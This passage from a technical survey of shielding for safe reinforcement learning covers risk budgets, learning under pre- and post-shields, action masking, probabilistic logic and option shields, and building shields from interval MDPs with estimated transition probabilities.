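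An agent that plans to take the risk only in s1 chooses the budgets (1,0), and one that plans to take it only in s2 chooses (0,1). The shield leaves both policies unchanged. An agent that plans to take the risk in both states would need (1,1), which the first rule forbids.

The proof of the theorem relied on two policies that differ only in s2 and that an ordinary shield cannot distinguish when the run reaches s1. A shield with risk budgets can distinguish them because the agent must commit to a budget for s2 before the run reaches s1.

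In this example, each saturated shield of Heck and colleagues corresponds to one fixed division of the budget between s1 and s2. With a risk budget, the agent chooses the division and can change it from run to run.

The shield leaves a safe policy unchanged only if the agent assigns suitable budgets. Suppose an agent chooses budgets (0.5, 0.5) and then proposes the risky action in s1 and the safe one in s2. Its policy is safe, but the shield lets it take the risky action only half the time. Such a shield also cannot simply be attached to a finished controller that outputs only actions, because something has to supply the budgets.

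### How close to the best safe policy?

If the values of V_min are exact, the best policy under the shield achieves as much reward as the best safe policy. This is because the shield allows any safe policy when each budget is set to that policy's risk from the next state onward. These budgets satisfy both rules because a policy's current risk is the average of its next risks, and none of those risks can be lower than V_min.

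The best safe policy may need memory, because the reward is discounted and the risk is not. An early reward is then worth more than a late one, while an accident counts the same at any time, so a risk in a given state can be worth taking early in the run but not later. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the budget provides all the memory needed, since some optimal policy depends only on the state and the budget.

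Using an upper bound V⁺ makes the second rule stricter, so it may exclude some safe policies. The 2025 theorem states that the best return under the shield approaches that of the best safe policy as V⁺ approaches V_min. The theorem assumes that some policy has a total risk strictly below p. Otherwise V_min(s0) equals p, and any overestimate at s0 would make the shield impossible to build.

*Robust Shielding* adds a figure for the loss at a given accuracy. Let e be the largest error of V⁺ in any state, and let

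ε = e / (e + p − V⁺(s0)).

For every safe policy, the shield accepts some policy whose runs differ from the original's with probability at most ε. If the total return always lies between −B and B, the agent therefore loses at most 2Bε. For discounted returns with rewards between −Z and Z and a discount factor γ, the loss is at most 2Zε/(1 − γ).

The closer the limit is to the minimal risk, the more accurate V⁺ has to be. In the shortcut example, suppose V⁺(s0) is 0.101 and e is 0.001. With p = 0.2, ε is 0.01 and the loss is at most 0.02B. With p = 0.102, the same error gives ε = 0.5 and the bound on the loss rises to B, so the theorem guarantees very little.

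When the shield uses a safety-relevant model, the theorem also requires the history in that model to determine everything the model leaves out. PACMAN's dots meet this condition because the agent's path determines which dots are left, but the passengers in the taxi example may not. Suppose a passenger appears with probability 0.5, and the taxi makes a manoeuvre with a collision risk of 0.4 only when a passenger appears. Its total risk is 0.2. But a shield whose model omits passengers cannot assign different budgets to the two cases. With a limit of 0.2, it lets the taxi make the manoeuvre at most half the time when a passenger is waiting. The taxi remains safe, but it may earn less than it would under the best safe policy.

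### Accumulated cost and linear programming

Earlier methods also added a number to the state. Sauté RL (Sootla et al., 2022) adds the unused part of a cost allowance and changes the reward when the allowance runs out. This number contains little information when the limit is on the probability of an accident. If a crash costs 1 and everything else costs nothing, an agent that has survived the first shortcut and one that took the detour both still have their full allowance of 0.2. Their risk budgets differ, with 0.111 left after the shortcut and 0.2 after the detour.

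A second difference is that Sauté RL applies the limit to every run. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 0.5 on the expected cost. The best safe policy chooses with equal probability between a path that costs 1 and a path that costs nothing. Its expected cost is 0.5, but every run on the first path exceeds the limit, so a method that checks each run separately cannot find this policy. The classical shield also blocks the first path.

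Linear programming can find the best safe policy without budgets if the whole model, including the rewards, is available. The program has a variable for each state-action pair, equal to the expected number of times the agent takes that action in that state. One set of constraints ensures that the agent leaves each state as often as it arrives there. Another constraint limits the expected number of moves into unsafe states to p. Because the run ends at the first accident, this is the same as limiting the probability of an accident to p.

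In the shortcut example, let T be the average number of shortcuts that the agent attempts. The total risk is then 0.1 + 0.09 · T, so a limit of 0.2 allows T to be at most 1.11. If each attempt earns one point, several policies are optimal. One always takes the first shortcut and takes the second with probability 0.123, the most that the risk budget allows after a first shortcut. Another chooses at the start, taking both shortcuts with probability 0.585 and neither otherwise. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues show that, for undiscounted rewards, if a best safe policy exists, one can always be obtained by choosing randomly at the start between at most two deterministic policies. For rules about order or timing, these policies must also track the automaton state.

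The disadvantage of linear programming is that the program can become very large. In a small PAC-MAN maze from *Robust Shielding*, the positions and directions of the agent and the ghost give 4,624 combinations. Each of the 28 free cells may also still contain a coin, so the full model has up to about 10¹² states, and the linear program would need variables for all of them. The risk budget requires V_min only for the 4,624 combinations of position and direction, and a learning algorithm can then search for a high reward in the full environment. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe their method as the first, to their knowledge, to guarantee safety throughout learning in this setting without linear programming.

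### Choosing budgets in practice

Because the budget can be any number between V_min(s) and 1, a table can no longer list every extended state, so the agent needs a neural network or some other way of generalising. Along with each action, the agent must also choose a budget for every possible next state. With three forklifts that can each make four moves, that already means 64 budgets. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that the larger state and action spaces may slow learning.

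For fixed budgets, the first rule is a single linear condition on the probabilities of the actions, so the agent loses nothing by mixing at most two actions at a time. In the 2025 implementation, the agent names two actions in order of preference. If the first fits the budget, the shield executes it. If only the second fits, the shield mixes the two and gives the first the highest probability that the budget permits. For example, an agent in s1 with a budget of 0.111 that prefers the shortcut to the detour takes the shortcut with probability 0.123. If neither action fits, the shield uses a weighted average of the permitted mixtures.

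*Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), also describes two simpler ways to divide the budget. The first fixes a series of allowances that add up to at most p and permits an action at step t only if its action risk is within that step's allowance. This is safe but wasteful, because it counts the same unavoidable risk at every step. In the shortcut example, even the safest action has a risk of 0.1 at each of the three steps, so the allowances would have to add up to at least 0.3.

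The second method carries unused risk forward. If the agent has budget b and takes an action with risk Q_min(s,a), the budget at the next state s′ is V_min(s′) + b − Q_min(s,a). After the first shortcut, the budget at s1 is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.19 = 0.11. The agent no longer has to choose any budgets, but every next state gets the same surplus over its minimal risk.

Giving each state an equal surplus is not always the best way to divide the risk budget. In an example from the tutorial, the agent moves to s1 with probability 0.1 and to s2 with probability 0.9, and the risk limit is 0.5. In both states, it can choose between a safe action and one that certainly violates the requirement. In s1, the risky action earns 2 and the safe one earns nothing. In the first version, both actions in s2 earn 1, so the agent should reserve a budget of 1 for s1 and take no risk in s2. In the second version, the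 risky action in s2 earns 1,000, so the agent should reserve nothing for s1 and 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 for s2. An equal surplus gives both states a budget of 0.5 in both versions. In the second, this yields an average return of about 451, compared with 500 for the best division.

Practical implementations nevertheless give every next state an equal surplus. In *Robust Shielding*, the learning algorithm chooses the mixture of actions, and the shield sets each next state's budget to its minimal risk plus the surplus, up to a maximum budget of 1. The shield uses the largest surplus that satisfies the first rule. If even a surplus of zero violates that rule, it uses a precomputed safe choice. The optimality theorem assumes that the agent can choose its budgets freely, so it does not cover this heuristic.

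*ProSh* has the agent assign a single risk value to each action and again divides the surplus equally among the next states. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this preserves the best safe policy in deterministic environments, where each action has only one possible next state, so the surplus doesn't have to be divided.

### What the experiments found

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the 2025 shield in six small simulated tasks:

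| Task | States | Risk limit p | Maximum steps per episode | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 40 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb 1 | 81 | 0.05 | 100 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb 2 | 900 | 0.05 | 250 | 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing 1 and 2 | 400 | 0.01 | 600 | 200,000 |
| PAC-MAN | over 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

In media streaming, the agent must keep a data buffer from running empty but may use the fast download option at most 20 times in 40 steps. In the colour bomb tasks, it crosses a slippery grid with bombs to reach a coloured zone, and in the bridge tasks it must get past lava. In PAC-MAN, it collects coins while avoiding one ghost. The state count for PAC-MAN leaves out the coins.

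The shielded agent learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update changes the policy. The three baselines were unshielded PPO; PPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable penalty for violations; and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which builds the constraint into each update.

The shielded agent stayed within the risk limit throughout training in every task. In the colour bomb and bridge tasks, its average return also reached or nearly reached the maximum of 1. In media streaming, where safety and reward conflict, its return improved but stayed below zero, the return when the buffer never runs empty.

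The safety results are consistent with the theorem but are a weak test of it. Training in media streaming lasts about 625 episodes, so a risk limit of 0.001 would allow less than one violation on average. A somewhat higher risk could easily go unnoticed in so few episodes. The experiments give better evidence on whether an agent can learn well with the additional decisions.

In most tasks, the shielded agent learned only slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO. The difference was much larger in the bridge tasks. PPO, which had no safety requirement, immediately found the fastest way to the goal, straight across the lava. The shielded agent had to find the bridge in one version and a path around the lava in the other. Even so, it needed no more than 100,000 steps in any task.

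PPO-Lagrangian and CPO appeared to learn the constraint, but neither optimised the reward in all the tasks, and the shielded agent clearly outperformed both in every one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suspected that the strict limits slowed these methods down, so they ran further experiments with a limit of 0.5. CPO then found the best policy in media streaming and the first colour bomb task while staying roughly within the limit, but it took much longer than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge in either task. In the second colour bomb task and both bridge tasks, neither method converged within a million steps.

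The shielded agent had a considerable advantage in this comparison because its shield had the exact probability of every danger, while the baselines had to learn about the dangers from experience. The experiments also did not compare the shield with any other, and Heck and colleagues did not test risk budgets in theirs. It is therefore unclear how much reward an agent gains in practice by choosing its own budgets instead of using a shield built from its past behaviour.

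## How does an agent learn while a shield restricts it?

A shield controls which actions take effect, and therefore what experience the agent can learn from. With a pre-shield, the agent chooses only among allowed actions, and learning works almost as usual. A post-shield may replace the action the agent proposes, so the learning algorithm must assign the reward to either the proposed action or the executed one.

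### One step of learning

Q-learning is a simple algorithm that shows the difference. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the total reward it will collect after taking action a in state s. (This is unrelated to the action risk Q_min.) When an action brings reward r and leads to state s′, the agent updates its estimate:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α · (r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)).

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ is the discount factor.

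Under a pre-shield, the agent looks up the allowed actions in s, takes the one with the highest estimate or tries another allowed one at random, and updates that action's estimate. The maximum in the formula covers only the allowed actions in s′. Pranger and Könighofer's tool represents the allowed actions as a mask with one true-or-false entry per action. Common algorithms such as deep Q-learning and PPO have versions that accept a mask. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that a pre-shield can be hard to integrate with algorithms that have no such version.

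A post-shield replaces unsafe actions that the agent proposes, so it works with any learning algorithm and even with a policy that is already trained. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes four ways to assign credit when this happens. Suppose a robot at a junction can go forward, left or right. The reward is −4 for going left and −2 for going right, and either ends the task. When the robot proposes going forward, which is unsafe, the shield sends it left, so it receives −4. All estimates start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. If a method penalizes unsafe proposals, the penalty is 3 points.

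| Action that receives the credit | Q(forward) after this step | Q(left) after this step | What the robot prefers in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| executed | 0 | −2 | forward, so it goes left |
| proposed | −2 | 0 | right |
| proposed, with penalty | −3.5 | 0 | right |
| both, with penalty for the proposed one | −3.5 | −2 | right |

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the executed action, which gives the robot an accurate estimate for going left. But if nothing else changes, the estimate for forward stays at 0 while the estimates for left and right approach −4 and −2, so the robot keeps proposing forward and loses 4 points each time. The error also spreads to earlier states, because their updates use the maximum estimate, which is 0. The robot can avoid this by ignoring blocked actions both when it computes the maximum and when it chooses an action. Brorholt and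 colleagues replace a blocked action with the allowed action that has the highest estimate, which in effect turns the post-shield into a pre-shield.

If the robot credits the outcome to the action it proposed, it learns what happens when it proposes forward. This leads it to the right choice here, but gives it no reason to avoid an unsafe proposal when the shield substitutes a good action. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that an optimal policy can then include unsafe proposals. Penalizing these proposals discourages them without requiring an accident, but does not guarantee that the final policy is free of them.

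Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. The agent can then learn about several actions in one step. In a 15 × 9 grid world with a moving opponent, only the agent that listed three actions and received no penalties found the best path. Agents that proposed a single action or received penalties learned a worse path.

The right method also depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn from actions that another rule selected, whereas PPO is on-policy and is designed to learn from actions that its current policy selected. According to the survey, crediting only the executed action may therefore suit off-policy algorithms better. For continuous actions such as steering angles, the penalty can grow with the distance between the proposed and executed actions.

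### When do convergence results carry over?

Many learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy in an MDP under suitable conditions. Alshiekh and colleagues show that these results still apply under a fixed shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. A pre-shield removes actions from the original MDP. Under a memoryless post-shield, proposing a in state s leads to s′ with probability P(s,σ_post(s,a),s′), which depends only on s, a and s′. If the shield chooses replacement actions at random, the probabilities it uses must not change over time.

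In this combined MDP, the reward is assigned to the proposed action. Q-learning's convergence theorem also requires the agent to keep updating its estimate for every available action. The robot that credits only executed actions violates this condition because it never updates its estimate for the forward action.

If the shield has memory, the agent has to observe that memory too. Under the three-second valve rule, an agent that observes only the water level and the valve position will find that its proposal to close the valve sometimes works and sometimes doesn't, for no visible reason. The agent faces an ordinary MDP again if its observation also includes the state of the rule's automaton. For the same reason, a risk budget has to be part of the agent's state. Alshiekh and colleagues add that the agent doesn't need to observe the shield's state if the current state of the environment already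 determines it.

A shield that changes during training makes the environment appear to change. The shield may now allow an action it used to override, so estimates from older experience can mislead the agent. This problem affects the δ-shield with iterative weakening, the shields that Heck and colleagues update between episodes, and shields that learn their model while the agent acts. The standard argument applies again only once the shield stops changing.

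Convergence also does not guarantee that the best policy under the shield is a good one. For absolute safety, however, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training under a fixed shield achieves the same final reward as the best safe policy, provided the shield guarantees safety and is permissive enough. The theorem assumes that the same shield stays in place after training.

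A stricter shield can prevent the agent from learning the best safe policy. In the shortcut example, an absolute threshold of 0.15 blocks both shortcuts, although taking one would stay within the total risk limit. The agent can never try either, so even a perfect learning algorithm converges to the two detours.

### Masking in policy-gradient methods

PPO belongs to the policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. A neural network gives each action i a score l_i, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

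π(i) = exp(l_i) / Σ_j exp(l_j).

A mask replaces the logits of blocked actions with a very large negative number before the softmax turns logits into probabilities. The probabilities of blocked actions become almost zero, and the others grow in proportion so that they add up to 1.

The mask also affects learning. In the simplest policy-gradient method, if the agent takes action a and then collects a return of G, each logit l_i changes in proportion to G · (1 − π(i)) for i = a and −G · π(i) for every other action. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with four equal logits. If the agent takes action 1, earns a return of 1, and action 3 is blocked, the changes are:

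| Action | Probability without mask | Change without mask | Probability with mask | Change with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (taken) | 0.25 | +0.75 | 0.33 | +0.67 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 3 (blocked) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) shows theoretically that the masked update is a valid policy gradient for the masked policy, so masking does not bias learning. PPO compares each action's probability before and after an update, and this comparison is correct only if both probabilities use the mask from the step in which the agent acted.

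If a shield filters the agent's actions but the algorithm still computes its updates from the action probabilities from before filtering, the agent learns about a different policy from the one it follows. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* that this mismatch can lead to a suboptimal policy even when the shield has perfect information.

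Training without a mask can also affect states that the agent has never visited. An action that is invalid in one state may be useful in another, but the same network produces the logits for both states. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) shows that updates that discourage an invalid action also change parameters shared across states, which can make the action exponentially less likely where it is valid.

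Masks can also cause numerical failures. In *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games* (2020), an agent with a hard mask learned quickly at first, but training collapsed after about 1.5 million steps. The network had put all its probability on an invalid move, so none was left to distribute among the valid ones. An agent with a softer mask avoided the collapse and needed 0.5 million steps to reach the level that a comparable agent without the mask reached after 4 million.

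### Learning speed and final reward

In early experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster. In the water-tank task, agents found an optimal policy with and without a shield, but the shielded ones needed much less time. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about surfacing and did not affect performance. In the grid worlds, the shielded agents may have learned faster partly because they updated several actions at once, which the unshielded agents did not do.

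In the drone experiments of *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agents learned with a masked version of PPO. In the task with the hostile second drone, agents with and without a shield eventually earned similar rewards, but the shielded agent reached them in a fraction of the time. In the task with wind and buildings, agents whose shields allowed a small risk learned faster than agents with no shield or a zero-risk shield, and they earned more reward than agents with no shield. In a similar pursuit task, Pranger and Könighofer found that the unshielded agent never learned to avoid its pursuer and kept earning little reward.

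Shielded agents learn faster partly because their runs last longer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr et al., 2023) studied six grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings and rewards are rare. In one task, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield it could not crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps, so it soon had a success to learn from. When the agents could see everything, they learned all six tasks quickly even without a shield, so a shield will probably save less time on easy tasks.

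But a shield does not lead the agent towards its goal. In "Evade", where the agent must get past a pursuer, an agent moving at random reached the goal in about 1 per cent of runs without a shield and 8 per cent with one. Training under the shield improved results only marginally. The shield rarely restricted the agent, and the actions it did block would seldom have led to a collision.

Shields can also slow learning down. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task, and that a post-shield reduces exploration whenever it overwrites an action. The paper suggests replacing the action with a similar one or with the agent's second choice. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a post-shield that intervenes only at the last moment can make the agent oscillate at the edge of the safe region.

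### Removing the shield after training

An agent that trained behind a mask may never have learned to avoid the blocked actions. Suppose the four logits in the masking example all start at 1, and training changes those of the three allowed actions to 4, −0.5 and −0.5, while the mask keeps the logit of the blocked action at 1. The agent takes its preferred action about 98 per cent of the time while the mask is on, but once it is removed, the agent has an almost 5 per cent chance of taking the blocked action on each visit to the state. In a real network, the blocked logit can also drift in either direction because it shares parameters with the others.

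A shield may still be worth removing if it is too strict for a task in which violations are merely unfortunate. Carr and colleagues add that a network is easier to verify without a shield. They trained agents for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. In some runs they removed the shield after 1,000 episodes, either suddenly or gradually. In the gradual case, they applied the shield with a probability that fell from 1 to 0, so the agent occasionally experienced the consequences of actions the shield would have blocked. The table shows the number of violations, counting at most one per episode and averaged over the six tasks.

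| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

After the sudden removal, the agents violated the requirement in 1,867 of the last 4,000 episodes, or 47 per cent. The agents that never had a shield violated it in 63 per cent of their episodes. A thousand safe episodes had therefore taught the agents little about avoiding danger. Gradual removal worked far better, and the agents kept most of the reward they had earned under the shield. But it did not eliminate violations, and no theorem limits how many will occur in another task. The shield therefore has to stay in place when each violation would be a serious accident.

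### Shields that reweight actions

A mask either blocks an action or leaves it alone. The probabilistic logic shields of Yang and colleagues instead make each action less likely the more dangerous it is. They calculate the probability P(safe | s,a) that action a is safe in state s and change the agent's policy π to

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s,a) / P_π(safe | s),

where P_π(safe | s) is the average safety of the actions under π. If every action is either completely safe or completely unsafe, this is the same as masking.

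The safety probabilities come from a short logic program, which combines rules with uncertain sensor readings. In an example adapted from Yang and colleagues, a car detects an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.28. If braking is always safe and the agent chooses each action half the time, the average safety is 0.64. The shield lowers the probability of accelerating to 0.5 · 0.28 / 0.64, or about 0.22, which reduces the risk of a crash from 0.36 to 0.16. Yang and colleagues prove that, by the program's estimates, the new policy is always at least as safe as the original one.

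The formula is differentiable, so the learning algorithm can calculate how a small change in the network affects the shielded policy. Training then improves the policy the agent actually follows, which removes the mismatch described above. Yang and colleagues prove that training converges to an optimal policy when the safety information is perfect.

When information is uncertain, the network can learn to offset the shield's effect. If accelerating brings more reward, training may raise the probability of accelerating before shielding to 0.78, so that the shielded car again accelerates half the time. Yang and colleagues therefore add a safety loss of −log P_π⁺(safe | s), which is zero for a completely safe policy and grows as the policy becomes less safe. The weight of this loss needs tuning. In a task where the agent collected stars near fires, raising the weight from 1 to 5 reduced the normalised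 return from 0.74 to 0.17 and increased the normalised violations from 0.01 to 0.50.

They compared their method with ordinary PPO and with a shield that rejects unsafe actions outright. The tests covered two versions each of the star task, a Pacman game and a car race, with 600,000 training steps and five repetitions. The sensors were more than 99 per cent accurate. The table shows averages over the six versions, with returns and violations on scales from 0 to 1.

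| Method | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a shield | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Shield that rejects actions | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Probabilistic logic shield | 0.68 | 0.33 |

The logic shield was the safest on average and also earned the most reward, but violations remained common, partly because its program usually considers only the next step. In the Pacman game, looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced normalised violations from 0.82 to 0.57 but increased the time per evaluation from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds. With four steps, an evaluation took 27 seconds.

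### Shielding longer manoeuvres

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, look further ahead by shielding options. An option is a ready-made behaviour that runs for several steps, such as "drive to the next intersection on the left". The agent chooses among options, and the shield reweights them with Yang and colleagues' formula, using the safety of each option instead of each action.

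An option's safety is the product of the safety probabilities of its steps, averaged over the ways the option can unfold. If an option always takes three steps that are each safe with probability 0.9, its safety is 0.9³ = 0.729. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the safety of each step is independent of the others, given the sequence of states and actions.

Calculating the average exactly would require the transition probabilities. Ascari and colleagues instead train a second network, the safety critic, to estimate the average from experience. After each step, the critic's estimate moves towards a target, which is the probability that the step is safe multiplied by the critic's estimate for the rest of the option. For example, if the step is safe with probability 0.9 and the estimate for the rest is 0.8, the target is 0.72. If the option has ended, the target is just 0.9. The logic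 program supplies the probability that each step is safe, so looking further ahead requires no extra logical inference.

Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent has four options, one for each direction, and must reach a fixed destination. In half of the episodes it is school time, and pedestrians block the shortest route. On a large map the agent must also avoid a military zone. On a smaller map it repeats its previous move with probability 0.3 whatever it chooses, so it cannot reliably stop at the last moment. They either trained the critic in advance or let it learn together with the agent, and repeated each experiment ten times with 500,000 steps.

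| Map and comparison method | Fewer violations, critic trained in advance | Fewer violations, critic learning with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Large map: options without a shield | almost none left | 87% |
| Large map: options with a Lagrangian penalty | almost none left | 83% |
| Small map: options with a Lagrangian penalty | 99% | 80% |
| Small map: logic shield for single actions | 98% | 75% |

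The option-shielded agents also learned an optimal or nearly optimal route on both maps. On the large map, the agent with the logic shield for single actions committed few violations but never learned to reach the destination. Options account for part of the option-shielded agents' success, since unshielded agents with options also solved the task. The first row of the table compares two agents with the same options, so it isolates the effect of the shield.

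Training the critic in advance requires experience from running options before it can protect them. The tests also used hand-designed options and assumed correct safety rules and noise-free sensors. Ascari and colleagues leave more realistic driving simulations to future work.

The method does not need a transition model, but it gives up the hard guarantee of a classical shield. Ascari and colleagues prove that, for options of limited length, repeating the exact calculation converges to the correct safety values, but this does not bound the error of a network trained on finite data. Even with a perfect critic, the shield only makes a dangerous option less likely, and the agent can still choose it if its estimated safety is above zero. Risk can also add up across options, because the method does not track a total risk limit.

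## How is a shield built when the transition probabilities must be estimated?

Shields that guarantee a total risk limit, such as those of Heck and colleagues, usually need exact transition probabilities. In practice, the designer often has only data from earlier runs or a simulator. A shield can still have a guarantee if it keeps the agent safe under all transition probabilities reasonably compatible with the data. It then has to be more cautious, by an amount that depends on the number of observations.

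### Why estimates alone are not enough

The simplest method is to estimate each probability by its observed frequency and compute the shield as if these estimates were exact. Any errors in the estimates carry over to the shield. In the shortcut example, an estimate of 0.1 for a crash probability of 0.12 was enough to break the risk limit. Errors of this size are common, since with a true probability of 0.12, about a third of all samples of 100 attempts contain 10 crashes or fewer.

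These errors tend to make the estimated minimal risk too low, because taking the minimum favours underestimates. Suppose an agent can choose among ten routes that each have a crash probability of 0.1, and the designer has observed 100 trips on each. The probability that at least one route shows six crashes or fewer is about 0.7. In that case, the shield uses a minimal risk of 0.06 or less, although the true value is 0.1.

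Point estimates can also miss rare accidents. An accident that occurs in 1 per cent of attempts has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 100 observed attempts. Its estimated probability is then zero, and the shield treats it as impossible.

### From counts to intervals

An interval MDP gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit, which avoids treating an estimate as exact. To build one, the designer counts how often action a was taken in state s in the data, N(s,a), and how often this led to state s′, N(s,a,s′). The designer then uses a statistical method to put an interval around the observed frequency, N(s,a,s′)/N(s,a).

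Hoeffding's inequality provides the simplest interval. For n independent observations, the frequency exceeds the true probability by c or more with probability at most exp(−2c²n), and the same bound applies to shortfalls. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) sets this expression equal to the error probability it is willing to accept and solves for c. If the whole interval may miss the true value with probability τ, each side gets τ/2, and the interval is

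N(s,a,s′)/N(s,a) ± √( ln(2/τ) / (2 · N(s,a)) ).

To halve the width, one needs four times as many observations.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to many kinds of random quantities, so it gives wider intervals than necessary for yes-or-no outcomes such as whether an attempt ends in a crash. The Clopper–Pearson interval instead uses the exact binomial distribution of the number of crashes. Its upper limit is the crash probability at which the observed number of crashes or fewer would occur with probability τ/2, and its lower limit is the one at which the observed number or more would occur with probability τ/2. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, found that Clopper–Pearson reached a given precision with fewer samples than Hoeffding's inequality in every case they compared. The difference is largest for rare events, which matter most to a shield. With τ = 0.05/3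 and no crash in 100 attempts, the upper limit is 0.155 using Hoeffding's inequality and 0.047 using Clopper–Pearson.

The guarantee requires all of the model's intervals to be correct at once, so the designer divides the total error probability among them. With a total of 0.05 and k intervals, each interval is allowed an error probability of τ = 0.05/k, and the probability that at least one misses its true value is at most 0.05. The number of observations needed for a given interval width grows only logarithmically in 1/τ, so a million intervals need about 3.7 times as many observations per action as three intervals of the same width.

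Many transitions need no interval. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that if an action has only one possible outcome, that outcome has probability 1, and that if an action has two, one interval is enough because the two probabilities add up to 1. They also skip parts of the model in which the probabilities cannot affect the result. In nine verification problems, using fewer intervals and better ones gave at least the same precision as the usual method, with 2 to 134 times fewer samples.

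The result is a PAC guarantee that the interval MDP contains the true MDP with probability at least 0.95. This probability is over the collection of the data, not over individual runs, so if the data are misleading, the shield may be too permissive in every run. With a risk limit of 0.2, the probability of an accident in a given run, counting both sources of chance, is at most 0.05 + 0.95 · 0.2 = 0.24. With a limit of 0.001, the bound is about 0.051, and almost all of it comes from the chance of misleading data.

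### Risk under the worst probabilities

An interval MDP is a special case of a robust MDP, which has a set 𝒫(s,a) of possible probability distributions for each state and action. One can think of it as a game in which the agent chooses the actions and an adversary then chooses the distribution from the set. The worst-case minimal risk V_rob(s) satisfies a modified Bellman equation:

V_rob(s) = 1 if s is in U,

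V_rob(s) = min_a max_{μ ∈ 𝒫(s,a)} Σ_s′ μ(s′) · V_rob(s′) otherwise.

As before, the smallest solution is the correct one. If the true MDP lies in the set, V_rob is at least the true minimal risk.

The adversary cannot simply use the upper limit of every dangerous transition, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose an action has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Risk from there | Interval | Worst choice |
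|---|---|---|---|
| crash | 1 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.15 |
| icy road | 0.5 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.35 |
| clear road | 0 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.50 |

The three lower limits add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 to distribute. The adversary adds 0.10, the most it can, to the most dangerous outcome and the remaining 0.15 to the next most dangerous. The worst-case risk is therefore 0.15 + 0.35 · 0.5 = 0.325. This calculation is quick, and value iteration can repeat it for every action in every round. The model checkers PRISM and Storm support it.

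The method assumes that the adversary can choose the distribution for each state and action independently, a property called rectangularity. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains how dynamic programming extends to this case. The independence assumption can make the result too pessimistic. For example, if wind makes either the northern or the southern road dangerous, but never both, a rectangular model still allows both to be dangerous. Accounting for such dependencies is NP-hard in general, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

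Loops can amplify small errors in the estimated probabilities. At each step, the robot stuck on the railway track is hit with probability 0.1, gets free with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays stuck, so its risk of eventually being hit is 0.5. If each of the two 0.1 estimates could be off by 0.05, the worst case is 0.15 for being hit and 0.05 for getting free. The risk is then 0.15/(0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75, which is 0.25 higher than the original estimate.

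### How many observations does the shortcut example need?

In the shortcut example, the crash probabilities of the two shortcuts and the last step are now unknown. Suppose each has an observed frequency of 0.1 and the total error probability is 0.05, so τ = 0.05/3. Let u be the upper Hoeffding limit. The worst-case minimal risk is u in all three states, and the worst-case risk of taking one shortcut is 1 − (1 − u)².

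| Observations of each | Worst-case minimal risk u | Worst-case risk of one shortcut | How often the agent may take the first shortcut (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.445 | no shield exists |
| 1,000 | 0.149 | 0.276 | up to 40% of the time |
| 10,000 | 0.115 | 0.218 | up to 83% of the time |
| 100,000 | 0.105 | 0.199 | always |

With 100 observations, even two detours could have a risk above 0.2, so no shield can guarantee that the risk stays within the limit. With 1,000 or 10,000, a shield exists, but the agent must choose at random between the first shortcut and the detour. The shield lets the agent take the first shortcut with certainty only after about 77,000 observations of each probability, and the true risk of doing so is 0.19.

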